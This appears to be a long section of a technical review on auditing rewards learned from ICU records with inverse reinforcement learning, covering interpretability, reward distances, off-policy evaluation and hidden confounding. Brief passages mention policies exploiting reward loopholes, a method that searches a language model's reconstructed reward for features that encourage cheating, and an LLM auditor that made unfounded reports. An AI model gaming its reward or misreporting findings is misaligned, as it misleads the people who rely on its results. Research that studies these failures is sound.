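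Whether a reward is interpretable depends only on its formula. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes an interpretable model as one whose form is restricted so that it is useful to someone or respects known facts about the field, such as that a risk can only rise with a certain measurement. The linear reward that Chang and colleagues learned from hospital records was interpretable in this sense, but it favoured high lactate, so an audit would have rejected it.

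An after-the-fact explanation is a simpler model that imitates a model nobody can read, and it can misrepresent the original. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race, because age and criminal history are correlated with race and could produce the same pattern.

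Predictive accuracy measures how often a policy agrees with doctors, which is weak evidence about the reward behind it. A policy can also perform very well in a simulator when its reward is wrong. In a sepsis simulation, the linear reward of Chang and colleagues had the wrong sign for glucose and was much further from the true reward than the additive reward was (a distance of 0.343 against 0.195), but its policy earned almost as much as the additive reward's policy.

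### The pneumonia model and asthma

In a well-known medical case, people caught a dangerous error by reading a model. In the mid-1990s, a large project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one method, which produced if-then rules, learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death.

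The rule was true of the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent patients with asthma home, without the care that had kept their risk low.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they scored 0.86 on a common measure of accuracy, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight, scored 0.77. The researchers still rejected the networks because, although they knew ways to correct the asthma error in a network, they could not tell what other similar errors it contained. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct it by changing the weight.

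Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model, with curves for single features and some pairs, on data from 14,199 pneumonia patients. It scored 0.857, slightly better than random forests, a less readable method, at 0.846. The asthma pattern appeared again, and the model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they too receive earlier or more aggressive care. The 1990s project had also used readable models but had not recognised either of these two new patterns, so a readable model protects patients only if someone reviews every term.

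### A reward in the form of a tree

The 2020 study of low blood pressure by Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez comes closest to such a reading of a learned reward. They interviewed intensivists and found that these clinicians tend to think of a measurement as acceptable or concerning, so they gave the reward the form of a decision tree. The tree divides each of five measurements (mean blood pressure, heart rate, urine output, creatinine and lactate) into low, medium and high, with boundaries learned from the data. This gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations, each with its own weight, which is its reward. For example, the combination of low blood pressure, low urine output, high heart rate, and medium lactate and creatinine has an extremely low reward.

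Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez used adversarial IRL to learn these weights from four-fifths of their 16,502 MIMIC-III patients and kept the rest for testing. A penalty on large weights pushed most of the weights towards zero, leaving about 73 for a clinician to read.

The tree reward led to a policy that matched 64 per cent of the doctors' decisions on the test patients, compared with 71 per cent for an opaque neural-network reward and 74 per cent for plain imitation. Most mismatches were off by a single dose level, and the main ones occurred at high doses. The tree's form may explain only part of the seven-point gap, because the neural network could use the patient's full state while the tree could use only five measurements. Adding many more was impossible, because the same design would need about 69 trillion weights for the 29 measurements that Chang and colleagues used.

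### One intensivist's verdict

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez showed the tree reward to a practising intensivist. He agreed that higher blood pressure and urine output should generally earn more reward, and confirmed that fluids and vasopressors are given to raise both. He also accepted the upper boundary for blood pressure and the lower one for urine output, which matched the level at which he would act. The general trends for heart rate, lactate and creatinine agreed with his idea of better health.

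He questioned the reward's boundary for low blood pressure, which at about 47 mmHg was lower than he expected. But he thought it might make sense as a state to avoid, since a doctor may act at 55 to keep the pressure from reaching 47. Other boundaries also differed from his own, and he suggested this was because blood pressure and urine output are the main targets of treatment. He rejected part of the middle of the scale, where the reward sometimes penalised creatinine more than blood pressure, because fluids and vasopressors can do little about creatinine.

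The exercise made him more confident about choosing a reward for future algorithms. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez offer it as a starting point for defining rewards, and it served that purpose, but it would have serious gaps as an audit.

The intensivist knew that the reward came from his profession's own decisions, so he had a reason to look for sense in it. He could find an explanation when a boundary differed from his own, and after he rejected the middle of the scale, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez suggested that the reward might not fit the decisions perfectly. Nobody had set out beforehand what would make the reward fail. Because he was the only reviewer, his personal habits can't be separated from the views of intensivists in general. He also saw only one reward, so nobody knows whether he would have accepted a wrong one too.

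He could also judge only what the reward contained. The tree scores only the patient's measurements, so it cannot capture the doctors' unstated aim of keeping the vasopressor dose low. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez do not mention this omission in their account of the review.

An audit that closed these gaps would have eight requirements, starting with the form of the reward.

### Readable form

A reward is readable if clinicians can use it to work out a patient state's score. Auditors can test this by showing clinicians pairs of states and asking which one the reward scores higher.

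Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran a similar test with a model that predicts apartment prices in New York. The model used either two features or eight, and some participants saw its formula while others saw only its predictions. People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. Those who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, behind even people who saw no formula. An additive reward with 29 curves could overwhelm clinicians in the same way.

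The neural-network reward in the 2020 study fails this requirement. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez did not show it to the intensivist because they had no clear way to summarise it.

### Stability across reruns

A team can test whether a learned reward is stable by learning it again with different random starting values and different samples of patients. Clinicians can infer little about the doctors in the records from any part of the reward that changes from run to run.

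Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez found that the tree reward gave the same combinations the highest and lowest values in every run, but the order of those in between varied. The intensivist's objections concerned this middle range, so he may have been criticising rankings that arose by chance in one run. Researchers who publish a reward should mark its unstable parts so that reviewers don't object to them or explain them away.

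### Measuring the distance between rewards

Comparing two runs by eye can be misleading, because potential-based shaping can make equivalent rewards look like opposites. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced EPIC, short for equivalent-policy invariant comparison, a distance between rewards that ignores shaping. It first converts each reward to a standard form:

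C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM

Here m(s) is the average reward in state *s* over all treatments and all next states, and M is the average of m over all states. Shaping changes R and these averages by amounts that cancel out. The earlier example of a patient with low or normal pressure shows the effect, with equal weight on every state and treatment:

| Pressure and action | Original reward | Shaped reward | Standard form of both |
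|---|---|---|---|
| Low, wait | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Low, give the drug | −0.5 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Normal, wait | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Normal, give the drug | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |

The original and shaped columns lead to the same decisions, even though their correlation is −0.7. Their standard forms are identical and easy for a clinician to read. An hour that ends at normal pressure scores 0.9 more than one that ends at low pressure, and giving the drug lowers the score by 0.5.

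EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two rewards' standard forms over a chosen set of transitions and converts it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites. If a reward added 0.5 for the drug instead of subtracting 0.5, its distance from the original would be 0.49 when all conceivable transitions are weighted equally.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance between two rewards limits how badly the best policy for one can do under the other, even if patients respond differently from before. But the limit is loose because it includes a factor that depends on how well the chosen transitions cover those that the policies produce. For a grid like the AI Clinician's, with 750 states and 25 actions, this factor could be as large as 14 million if all transitions are weighted equally, so only distances extremely close to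 zero give a useful guarantee.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) shows that EPIC gives no such guarantee for the worst case over all pairs of policies. The measures it proposes do, and they also ignore S′-redistribution, but they require the transition probabilities, which medical researchers can only estimate. EPIC does not need these probabilities, but computing its standard form exactly requires every transition, which is feasible only in small environments (*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, 2025).

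A distance between reward functions can show whether two training runs agree and how much an edit has changed a reward. In a hospital, it can't show that a learned reward is correct, because nobody knows the true reward to compare it with.

### A known range of alternatives

Stable results do not rule out other explanations, because repeated runs of one algorithm may keep finding the same kind of reward. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez acknowledge that other interpretable rewards might also explain the decisions. An auditor should search for a reward that fits the records almost as well as the learned one but differs from it as much as possible, then show clinicians both. The ventilation study by Yu and colleagues fails this requirement because they presented only the learned weights, even though equal weights fitted nearly as well.

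Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping the rewards that different methods produce and putting more trust in the larger groups. This makes sense if the methods err in different ways. But methods that use the same discount factor, model of how patients respond and set of charts may agree because they make the same mistake.

### Faithfulness to the policy in use

Clinicians should be shown the same reward that the system uses to generate its recommendations. To test this, a team can compute the best policy from the published reward alone and compare its choices with the system's recommendations for each patient.

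In the 2020 study, the algorithm trained its policy on the tree's score plus a shaping term, while the intensivist saw only the tree. In theory, shaping doesn't change the best policy, but a policy learned from limited data only approximates it, so the comparison is still necessary. The additive reward of Chang and colleagues clearly fails, because most of its policy's agreement with doctors came from the part of the training that imitated them. A clinician who had studied the curves would have learned little about why the policy recommended a particular dose.

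### Behaviour when the reward is optimised

A reward can look sensible and still lead to bad treatment once an algorithm optimises it. Skalse and colleagues explain that high accuracy on a test set does not rule this out, because optimising a reward changes which situations arise, and the reward may be wrong in the new ones.

An auditor who watches the policy only under ordinary conditions can also miss a wrong reward. Suppose doctors prefer drug A to drug B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The policy gives A every time, so its behaviour looks correct. When the pharmacy runs out of A, the policy switches to C, the doctors' last choice. Gleave and colleagues make the same point with an abstract version of this example.

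Auditors should therefore optimise a policy for the reward, run it on simulated patients under ordinary and altered conditions, and read individual courses of treatment. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, recommends logging every run in full, with a separate entry for each component of the reward and flags for particular behaviours. Auditors cannot detect a policy that exploits a loophole from the total reward alone, because exploiting the loophole raises the total.

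An audit also needs to check the simulated patients. A model of patients' responses could learn the asthma pattern from hospital records, and then even a flawless reward could lead to a policy that withholds intensive care from people with asthma.

### Traceable data and choices

*Explainable AI in Healthcare* defines accountability as the degree to which each decision can be traced to a specific version of a model. For a learned reward, the documentation must also cover the choice of patients, measurements, units, time steps and discount factor. The documentation is sufficient if another team can use it to rebuild the reward and find the source of every input.

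In the pneumonia data, 91 per cent of patients had a heart rate recorded as zero, a code for "not measured or assumed normal". Nobody had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Caruana and colleagues discovered this because the model's curve for heart rate had a strange shape. A reviewer who saw only the curve might have come up with a physiological explanation for it.

Poorly documented data can also make a model look better than it is. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) found that two features in a widely used US health survey explained the high accuracy of published screening models for heart disease. Both features describe what happens after a diagnosis, so they are useless for finding undiagnosed people. A learned reward could contain a similar error if it included a measurement that staff take only because they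 have already decided to treat.

### Editing and retesting

Reviewers need to be able to change a reward and run new tests after each change. Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model is easy to edit. An expert can redraw the asthma term so that asthma raises the risk, or delete it without shifting the average prediction, because each of the model's curves averages zero over the training patients. But an expert who corrected only the asthma term would leave the suspicious terms for chronic lung disease and chest pain unchanged.

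Deleting a term from a reward can make the reward worse. In the earlier example of the doctor who wanted a mean pressure of at least 65, the linear reward had a weight of 0.125 on mean pressure and a misleading −0.05 on systolic pressure. A reviewer might reasonably object to the negative weight and set it to zero. A rise in mean pressure from 50 to 70 would then earn 2.5 points instead of 1, and a rise from 70 to 90 would earn another 2.5 instead of none. Both weights would look sensible, but an algorithm optimising this reward would keep pushing the pressure up. After such an edit, the team has to relearn the remaining weights, recompute the policy and repeat the checks on its behaviour.

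Researchers have begun to use IRL in this way on language models. *IR³* (2026) reconstructs the reward implicit in a trained model's behaviour as a separate network, then searches that network for features that encourage cheating and tries to repair them.

### Independent reviewers and criteria fixed in advance

Reviewers should be independent of the developers, and the criteria for passing should be set before anyone sees the reward. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) used a strict version of this approach on models that predict death or disability after a stroke. They trained eight models, made 24 copies with one planted flaw each, such as a risk factor whose effect was reversed, and mixed the copies with the originals. The auditor, a large language model called GPT-6 Astra, could query each model but not see inside it. Liu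 and Yang fixed the judging rules before the first run, and a program applied them.

The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, but it also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that the program could check, 60 per cent failed. Most of the failures described real steps in the model's predictions that were too small to count, but 15 per cent of all checkable reports described something the model did not contain. Without fixed criteria, separating the serious flaws from the rest would have been hard. A script written for the purpose found all 24 planted flaws, which suggests that auditors can leave known kinds of error to a simple program.

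Before the first run, Liu and Yang found that their tool's error messages exposed the layer of code that added the flaws. They fixed this to keep the auditor blind.

The same design would work for rewards. A team could show clinicians pairs of rewards, one learned from the records and one deliberately corrupted, and ask which is which. A reviewer who guesses has about a 3 per cent chance of getting five pairs in a row right. The review in the 2020 study included no such comparison, so it fails this requirement.

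### When a wrong reward looks right

Experts who inspect a learned reward compare it with what they already believe. They may therefore approve a familiar-looking reward that is wrong about the doctors it was learned from, or reject a correct one that looks odd. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) includes this confirmation bias among the main criticisms of explainable AI.

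People can easily find reasons for a pattern. In the pneumonia model, the predicted risk of death jumps at about age 67 and again at about 86, but the curve alone doesn't show why. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first jump, and that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently. They add that the second jump could also be an artefact.

Liu and Yang's auditor listed 601 relationships in the unflawed models that it considered unexpected. Only 11 per cent of them held up in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6 per cent of randomly chosen pairs. Clinicians are therefore right to be suspicious of odd patterns, but they would lose some real ones if they rejected them all. Among the unexpected relationships that also passed a check on the training data, 33 per cent held up, so clinicians should test a surprising pattern on data before rejecting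 it.

The asthma rule was odd but true, and using it to decide who gets care would have been a mistake. Reviewers should therefore answer separately whether doctors were pursuing the goal that each part of a reward describes and whether anyone should pursue it. More records of decisions can help answer the first question, and evidence about patients' outcomes can help answer the second.

How a model is presented also affects which errors reviewers catch. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues included two apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, which the model priced far too high. Participants who could see the formula were less likely to correct these prices than those who could not. Those who saw the formula did better in an experiment where everyone made an estimate before seeing the model. In another experiment, a note pointed out the unusual apartments, and the disadvantage essentially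 disappeared. The participants were laypeople, and clinicians may react differently, but an audit can easily adopt both measures. Reviewers could sketch the curve they expect before seeing the learned one, and the plots could mark ranges where few patients had readings.

### Interpretable models and their critics

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can read from the start, instead of black boxes with explanations attached. If an explanation is right in 90 per cent of cases, users don't know which 10 per cent it gets wrong. Rudin also argues that readable models don't have to be less accurate, because simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well on structured data such as laboratory results.

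Much of the recent evidence supports Rudin's claim about accuracy. Liu and Yang's eight unflawed models, which ranged from logistic regression to neural networks, scored between 0.789 and 0.794 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. In the heart-disease survey, a readable model did as well as far more complex ones once the researchers had removed the two misleading features. But the neural networks of the 1990s were clearly better than logistic regression on one dataset, and the tree reward matched fewer decisions than the opaque one. Whether a readable model loses accuracy can depend on which readable form it takes.

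Rudin's criticism of explanations is less compelling than it was in 2018. Liu and Yang's auditor produced formulas that accounted for an average of 97.6 per cent of the variation in the models' predictions. But the formulas were hardly readable, with a median of 128 terms, and they were least accurate for neural networks.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist who works on machine learning for health, also distrusts explanations but doubts that transparency is the remedy. Cinà and colleagues report that she and her co-authors accept that explanations can help people understand a model in general, but reject explanations of individual cases because users often cannot tell whether these make sense and fall back on intuition. According to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of a talk she gave in 2020, she expects transparency to make doctors trust a model too much.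 She wants them to know when a model is likely to be wrong, and sees a role for transparency in "aggressive audits" for bias.

Cinà and colleagues answer that explanations of single cases can work with health records, where each input has a clear meaning. A doctor who sees that a prediction depends on the patient's glucose level can judge whether that makes sense. That is much harder when the explanation is a highlighted patch of an X-ray.

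Some philosophers care less about understanding models. Their position, reliabilism, as Grote (2023) describes it in *The Allure of Simplicity*, is that medicine should judge a model as it judges a drug, by whether it works. Grote objects that a model's performance carries over to new settings less dependably than a drug's effect. Some models that detected covid-19 in chest X-rays, for example, relied on text markers and the position of the patient's shoulders. Grote prefers complex models with built-in parts that clinicians can interpret. Cinà and colleagues see no need to choose between testing a model and understanding it, and they note that developers can discard implausible models before paying for a trial.

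The disagreement is narrower for learned rewards. An audit examines the whole reward before anyone uses it on a patient, which is the kind of transparency Ghassemi supports. Reliabilists would want a trial, but someone first has to decide which reward to test, and an audit is a better basis for that decision than action matching.

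## Limited data: rare treatments and unrecorded observations

Researchers who learn rewards from charts usually list limited data as an obstacle, but the term covers three different problems. A study may have too few patients. It may have thousands of patients, but nearly all those with the same condition received the same treatment. Or the charts may leave out something the clinician saw at the bedside. Adding patients from the same hospital solves only the first problem, because the new charts will reflect the same treatment habits and omit the same observations.

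### Too few patients

Even a large database can contain few patients who fit a particular research question. The OVISS team screened 499,596 admissions, according to The Bottom Line, and excluded 475,881 because the patients were not adults in septic shock. They learned their vasopressin rule from 3,608 patients, less than 1% of the number screened.

Counting decisions instead of patients makes a dataset look larger. *Insulin4RL* (2026), a dataset on insulin treatment in intensive care, contains 376,310 decision points from 12,209 patients. An average infusion has about 28 decision points, all for the same patient and probably from the same few doctors, so they provide less evidence about doctors' goals than 28 decisions about different patients would. Bayesian IRL multiplies one probability for every decision as if each were separate evidence, which can make its range of plausible rewards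 too narrow. A team can get a more accurate margin of error by resampling whole patients.

A more detailed description of the patient also leaves less data for each combination of state and treatment. The AI Clinician's data contain roughly 240,000 four-hour steps, an average of only about 13 for each of its 18,750 combinations.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, showed how unstable such groupings can be. They sorted sepsis patients into 100 groups by their current measurements and learned a treatment policy, then repeated the process four times with different random starting points for the sorting. The new policies agreed with the original on only 26 per cent of treatments. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14 per cent. Random choice among the 25 treatments would give 4 per cent agreement.

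### Treatments that clinicians rarely vary

Doctors choose some treatments far more often than others, so an average of 13 steps per combination leaves too few for the rare ones. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) studied drugs against blood clots in 44,894 Korean stroke patients. Doctors gave 58.9 per cent of them two antiplatelet drugs and 1.7 per cent a single one, a ratio of 35 to 1.

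Some patients never receive certain treatments. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (2026) calls it a positivity violation when a strategy prescribes an action in a situation where clinicians never took it, which makes any estimate for patients who pass through that situation unreliable. Such a violation breaks the overlap assumption that counterfactual rewards rely on.

A reward cannot be tested in a situation where every doctor makes the same choice. Suppose every doctor gives a vasopressor to patients in severe shock, and the drug raises the chance of normal blood pressure within an hour from 0.1 to 0.8. If the reward for normal pressure is 1, the drug adds 0.7 to the expected reward, so doctors who always treat must put its penalty below 0.7. But the charts contain no untreated patients in severe shock, so a model has to estimate their chance of recovering normal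 pressure from patients who were less ill. If it estimates 0.7 instead of 0.1, the same decisions imply a penalty below 0.1, and a clinician who reads the reward will conclude that doctors see almost no downside to the drug. Revealing the mistake would require data on a patient in severe shock whose doctor withheld the drug.

Gottesman and colleagues saw this type of error when they searched for better sepsis treatment policies. Their algorithm tended to recommend minimal treatment for the patients with the worst organ failure. Doctors treat nearly all such patients aggressively, and many die anyway. The algorithm had no data on untreated patients this ill, so it rated minimal treatment above the aggressive treatments, which had poor recorded outcomes.

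A cautious response to limited data is to look only at situations where clinicians disagree. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) searches for a small set of clinical contexts in which clinicians make very different choices, traces the effects of those choices, and limits its recommendations to those contexts. A learned reward is also easiest to test there, because the charts show several treatments and what followed each. The method makes no recommendations where clinicians all do the same thing, which may include the most dangerous states. The disagreement also needs explaining, because two patients who look alike in the chart may have looked different at the bedside.

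### Why long stays defeat off-policy evaluation

Anyone who derives a policy from a learned reward will want to know how patients would fare under it. The IRL loop often needs a similar estimate for each candidate policy. Importance sampling, the family of methods behind the AI Clinician's score, gives each recorded stay a weight:

w = Πₜ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) ÷ π_doc(aₜ | sₜ)

The product has one factor for each step *t* of the stay. Each factor is the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded treatment, divided by the probability that doctors would. Suppose doctors choose treatment A 60 per cent of the time and treatment B 40 per cent, while the new policy chooses A 90 per cent of the time and B 10 per cent. Each step with A multiplies the weight by 1.5, and each step with B multiplies it by 0.25. After 13 steps, a patient who always received A has a weight of 195, and a patient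 who received B three times and A ten times has a weight of 0.9.

A policy that recommends only one treatment at each decision gives the others a probability of zero, so one disagreement with the clinician removes the whole stay from the estimate. The policy based on the additive reward for low blood pressure matched 74.7 per cent of clinicians' decisions. A full 72-hour record in two-hour steps contains 35 decisions with a later reading to show the result. If matches were independent, the chance of matching all 35 would be 0.747³⁵, or about 4 in 100,000. Even if all 9,404 stays in that study had lasted the full 72 hours, the expected number of complete matches would be about 0.35.

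In practice, one match between the policy and the doctor makes another more likely. A stable patient who needs no drugs at noon, for example, probably needs none at two o'clock. More stays therefore match the policy throughout than the calculation implies, but those stays are unusual. In the sepsis evaluation by Gottesman and colleagues, an average of 25 patients had treatment that matched the policy throughout. Their stays averaged only 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for patients in general. Even a policy that always made the doctors' most common choice fully matched only 167 of the 3,855 patients, and those 167 stayed for an average of 6 steps.

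Researchers express this loss as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted patients that would give an estimate of about the same precision:

ESS = (Σ w)² ÷ Σ w²

Four patients with equal weights have an effective sample size of 4. If one patient has a weight of 9 and the other three have weights of 1, the effective sample size is 12² ÷ 84, or about 1.7.

The length of the time step has a strong effect, because shorter steps mean more decisions to match. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, divided the same 18,377 intensive-care stays into steps of four different lengths and tested policies on about 2,750 of them:

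| Length of step | Most steps in a stay | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 10 | 306 |
| 4 hours | 20 | 162 |
| 2 hours | 40 | 81 |
| 1 hour | 80 | 48 |

Part of the decline occurs because Sun and Tang accepted a smaller effective sample for shorter steps when they selected policies. A second group of policies, trained differently, showed no steady decline. Its effective sample was 431 with eight-hour steps, 67 with four-hour steps and 160 with one-hour steps.

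On a scale where survival scores 100 and death 0, the doctors' treatment scored 94.1. The candidate policies' estimated scores tended to be close to 100 when the effective sample of patients was small and to fall as it grew. One policy scored 96.9 on the test patients with an effective sample of 2.2.

The effective sample can be very small even when episodes are short. Rhee's stroke patients had only two decisions each, but the effective sample was 0.21 per cent of the cohort, or about 94 patients. It was this small because patients who receive rare treatments can get very large weights. Doctors gave an anticoagulant alone to 2.5 per cent of patients. If a policy always recommends that treatment for a patient whose doctors had a 2.5 per cent chance of choosing it each time, two matches give a weight of 40 × 40 = 1,600, compared with about 3 for two matches on the most common treatment.

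### What the remedies cost

Evaluating a less rigid policy can keep more stays in the estimate. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2020) recommends a set of nearly equivalent treatments in each state and evaluates a softened policy, which let its researchers use nearly all the test stays. Sun and Tang softened their policies by following the recommendation 90 per cent of the time and the doctors' usual pattern otherwise. A disagreement then multiplies a stay's weight by 0.1 instead of 0. However, the estimate describes a policy closer to ordinary care than the one being proposed, and five disagreements still divide the weight by 100,000.

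Sun and Tang also capped the weights so that a few patients could not dominate the estimate. The cap makes the estimate steadier but also biased, because it reduces the influence of the patients whose treatment most resembled the policy. Longer time steps leave fewer decisions to match, but an eight-hour step merges everything a doctor did during a shift into one action, which hides the trade-offs a doctor makes when reconsidering a vasopressor every half hour.

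Another approach is to train a model of how patients respond to treatment and use it to predict the results of the learned policy. The model learns from every recorded step, including those in stays that later depart from the policy, but its estimates can be far too high. In the data of Gottesman and colleagues, the doctors' treatment had a value of about 30, and a policy that saved every patient in stays of the usual length would have scored about 50. The model's estimate for the learned policy was about 70, which would require that nobody died and that patients left intensive care in less than half the usual time.

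Fitted Q-evaluation trains a separate network to estimate the long-run value of a fixed policy. Rhee found that values read directly from the network that had produced the policy were 5 to 131 times as large as the fitted Q-evaluation estimates. Fitted Q-evaluation avoids much of this overestimation, but it depends on a network flexible enough to represent the true values.

Treatments such as vasopressors are rare in patient records, so *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (2026) adds synthetic patient histories to make the training data more balanced. But the models that generate these histories learned from existing charts, so they can't add evidence about a treatment that doctors never gave to a certain kind of patient.

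The simulator in *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) adds outside knowledge by combining simplified equations of physiology with a neural network fitted to a single patient's record. That patient had only one course of treatment, so the equations must supply much of what the simulator predicts about any other course.

In *Defining admissible rewards for high-confidence policy evaluation in batch reinforcement learning*, Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez limit the choice of reward to those whose policies perform not too differently from past practice and can be evaluated with high confidence. This suits an audit, because reviewers then consider only rewards whose consequences they can check. The limit is a minor drawback when the aim is to describe what doctors want, since a reward learned from their decisions should lead to similar decisions. It matters more when the aim is to improve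 on those decisions, because it can exclude a good reward whose policy would be new.

None of these methods corrects a wrong belief about what a treatment does. Zhao points out that cautious algorithms reduce extrapolation but cannot recover causal effects that cannot be identified from the records. Agreement between several estimators is a useful check, but they may all share the same false assumption, most often that the chart contains everything that mattered.

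### What the clinician saw and the chart lacks

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Treatment A is best for patients with low blood pressure and treatment B for those with high blood pressure. A quarter of patients have low pressure, and doctors always choose correctly. If the dataset omits blood pressure, the patients all look alike, yet a quarter received A and the rest B. Ordinary IRL may then infer that B earns the higher reward and that doctors erred in a quarter of cases. Under the graded choice rule with σ set to 1, it would estimate B's reward to be 1.1 higher than A's for every patient, a preference that no doctor in the example has.

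The missing measurement also distorts the estimated effects of treatment, a problem called hidden confounding. Suppose 60 per cent of the low-pressure patients recover with A and only 40 per cent would recover with B, while 90 per cent of the high-pressure patients recover with B. The chart shows recovery in 60 per cent of cases after A and 90 per cent after B, so B looks better for everyone. Inverse propensity weighting cannot correct this, because every patient in the chart appears to have had the same 25 per cent chance of receiving A. The data also seem to have good overlap, meaning that similar patients received both treatments, although no patient with low pressure received B.

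No statistical test can prove that a dataset contains every confounder, as Gottesman and colleagues stress, so someone who knows the disease has to judge whether it does. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez's tree reward predicted high doses poorly, and they suspected this was partly because doctors in extreme cases rely on many factors beyond its five measurements. They also acknowledged that doctors base some decisions on information the data don't include.

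Charts can contain indirect traces of unrecorded observations. For example, a doctor who orders an extra lactate test may be worried about something that isn't in the data. Zhao warns that filling in missing values can erase this signal. A flag for each new reading, like those in Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez's data, preserves some of it.

Researchers can also calculate how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain a result away, as the OVISS team did. Rhee's study shows that this calculation can give false reassurance. With a reward based on disability three months after the stroke and a penalty for early deterioration, a learned policy appeared to outperform doctors by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). Rhee calculated that a hidden factor would need an association of about 18 to 1 with both treatment and outcome to explain this gain away. But that figure partly measures precision, because it comes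 from dividing the gain by its variation between test runs.

Rhee then predicted each patient's disability and early deterioration from measurements taken before treatment and subtracted these predictions from the reward. The gain fell to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant. The original reward had mostly reflected how ill patients were when they arrived, which was already in the records. Rhee estimates that the subtraction may also have reduced the real benefit by up to 27 per cent, but correcting for this would not restore the original gain. A reward built from patients' outcomes therefore needs this check as well as a search for hidden factors.

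### Measuring how much is missing

Ordinary IRL takes the chart as complete and treats unexplained decisions as noise or error. Benac and colleagues start from the opposite assumption, that the doctors chose well, and ask how much unrecorded information it would take to make their decisions look optimal. Their method, minimum-perturbation IRL, solves this problem:

minimise Σₙ ‖zₙ‖ over every zₙ and θ, subject to Σₙ,ₜ d(aₙₜ, π*(zₙ, xₙₜ)) ≤ ζ

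Here xₙₜ is what the chart shows in stay *n* at step *t*, and aₙₜ is the treatment the doctor chose. π* is the best policy for a reward with parameters θ, *d* measures how far the policy is from the doctor's choice, and ζ is the total mismatch allowed. Each stay has its own zₙ, a set of numbers that stands in for whatever the chart lacks. If every zₙ is zero, this is ordinary IRL. With no limit on its size, zₙ could encode all the doctor's decisions, so the method looks for the smallest values that keep the total mismatch within ζ.

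The size of zₙ means something only if its effect on the reward is fixed. Otherwise, the algorithm could halve every zₙ, double its effect, and leave all decisions unchanged. Benac and colleagues therefore use this form:

r(zₙ, x, a) = r̄(x, a) + Σₖ κ(x, μₖ) zₙ,ₖ,ₐ

The term r̄ is a reward that all stays share. Each μₖ ("mu") is a reference point in the space of possible readings, and κ ("kappa") is near 1 for readings close to that point and near 0 for distant ones. The number zₙ,ₖ,ₐ is a bonus or penalty for treatment *a* in stay *n* when the patient's readings are near point *k*. The size of zₙ is the sum of the absolute values of these numbers.

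The algorithm works in two phases:

1. It sets every zₙ to zero and learns the shared reward from the chart alone.
2. It freezes that reward and learns the zₙ. Penalties keep the numbers small and confine them to a few reference points. Another penalty keeps the policy for zₙ = 0 close to the result of the first phase, so that any better fit has to come from zₙ.

In the blood-pressure example, the first phase would favour B for everyone. The second would add a bonus for A in the quarter of stays where doctors chose it and leave the other stays almost unchanged.

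### From simulated choices to intensive care

Benac and colleagues first tested the method in a simulation where they knew what information was missing. A traveller crosses a square and turns left or right according to a hidden instruction, while the algorithm is given only the traveller's position. At the turning point, ordinary IRL matched 67.9 per cent of actions, and the new method matched 99.6 per cent. The average size of zₙ rose with the number of hidden instructions, not the number of turns. It was 1.2 with one turn, 1.1 with two turns that depended on the same instruction, and 2.7 when each turn had its own instruction.

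In a simulator of slow-growing brain tumours, the method had to explain 30 monthly chemotherapy decisions. Hiding more of the tumour measurements raised the size of zₙ from 0.54 to 0.91 and then to 1.65. When the month was the only input, ordinary IRL failed mainly around months 3, 9 and 22, and the method placed its largest corrections near those months. The method can therefore indicate both how much information is missing and when.

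The hospital test used 1,684 admissions with low blood pressure from MIMIC-IV, with hourly steps and four options: no treatment, a vasopressor, fluid, or both. Benac and colleagues gave the algorithm all 14 clinical measurements and the time, or the time with a few measurements that predict treatment poorly, or the time alone:

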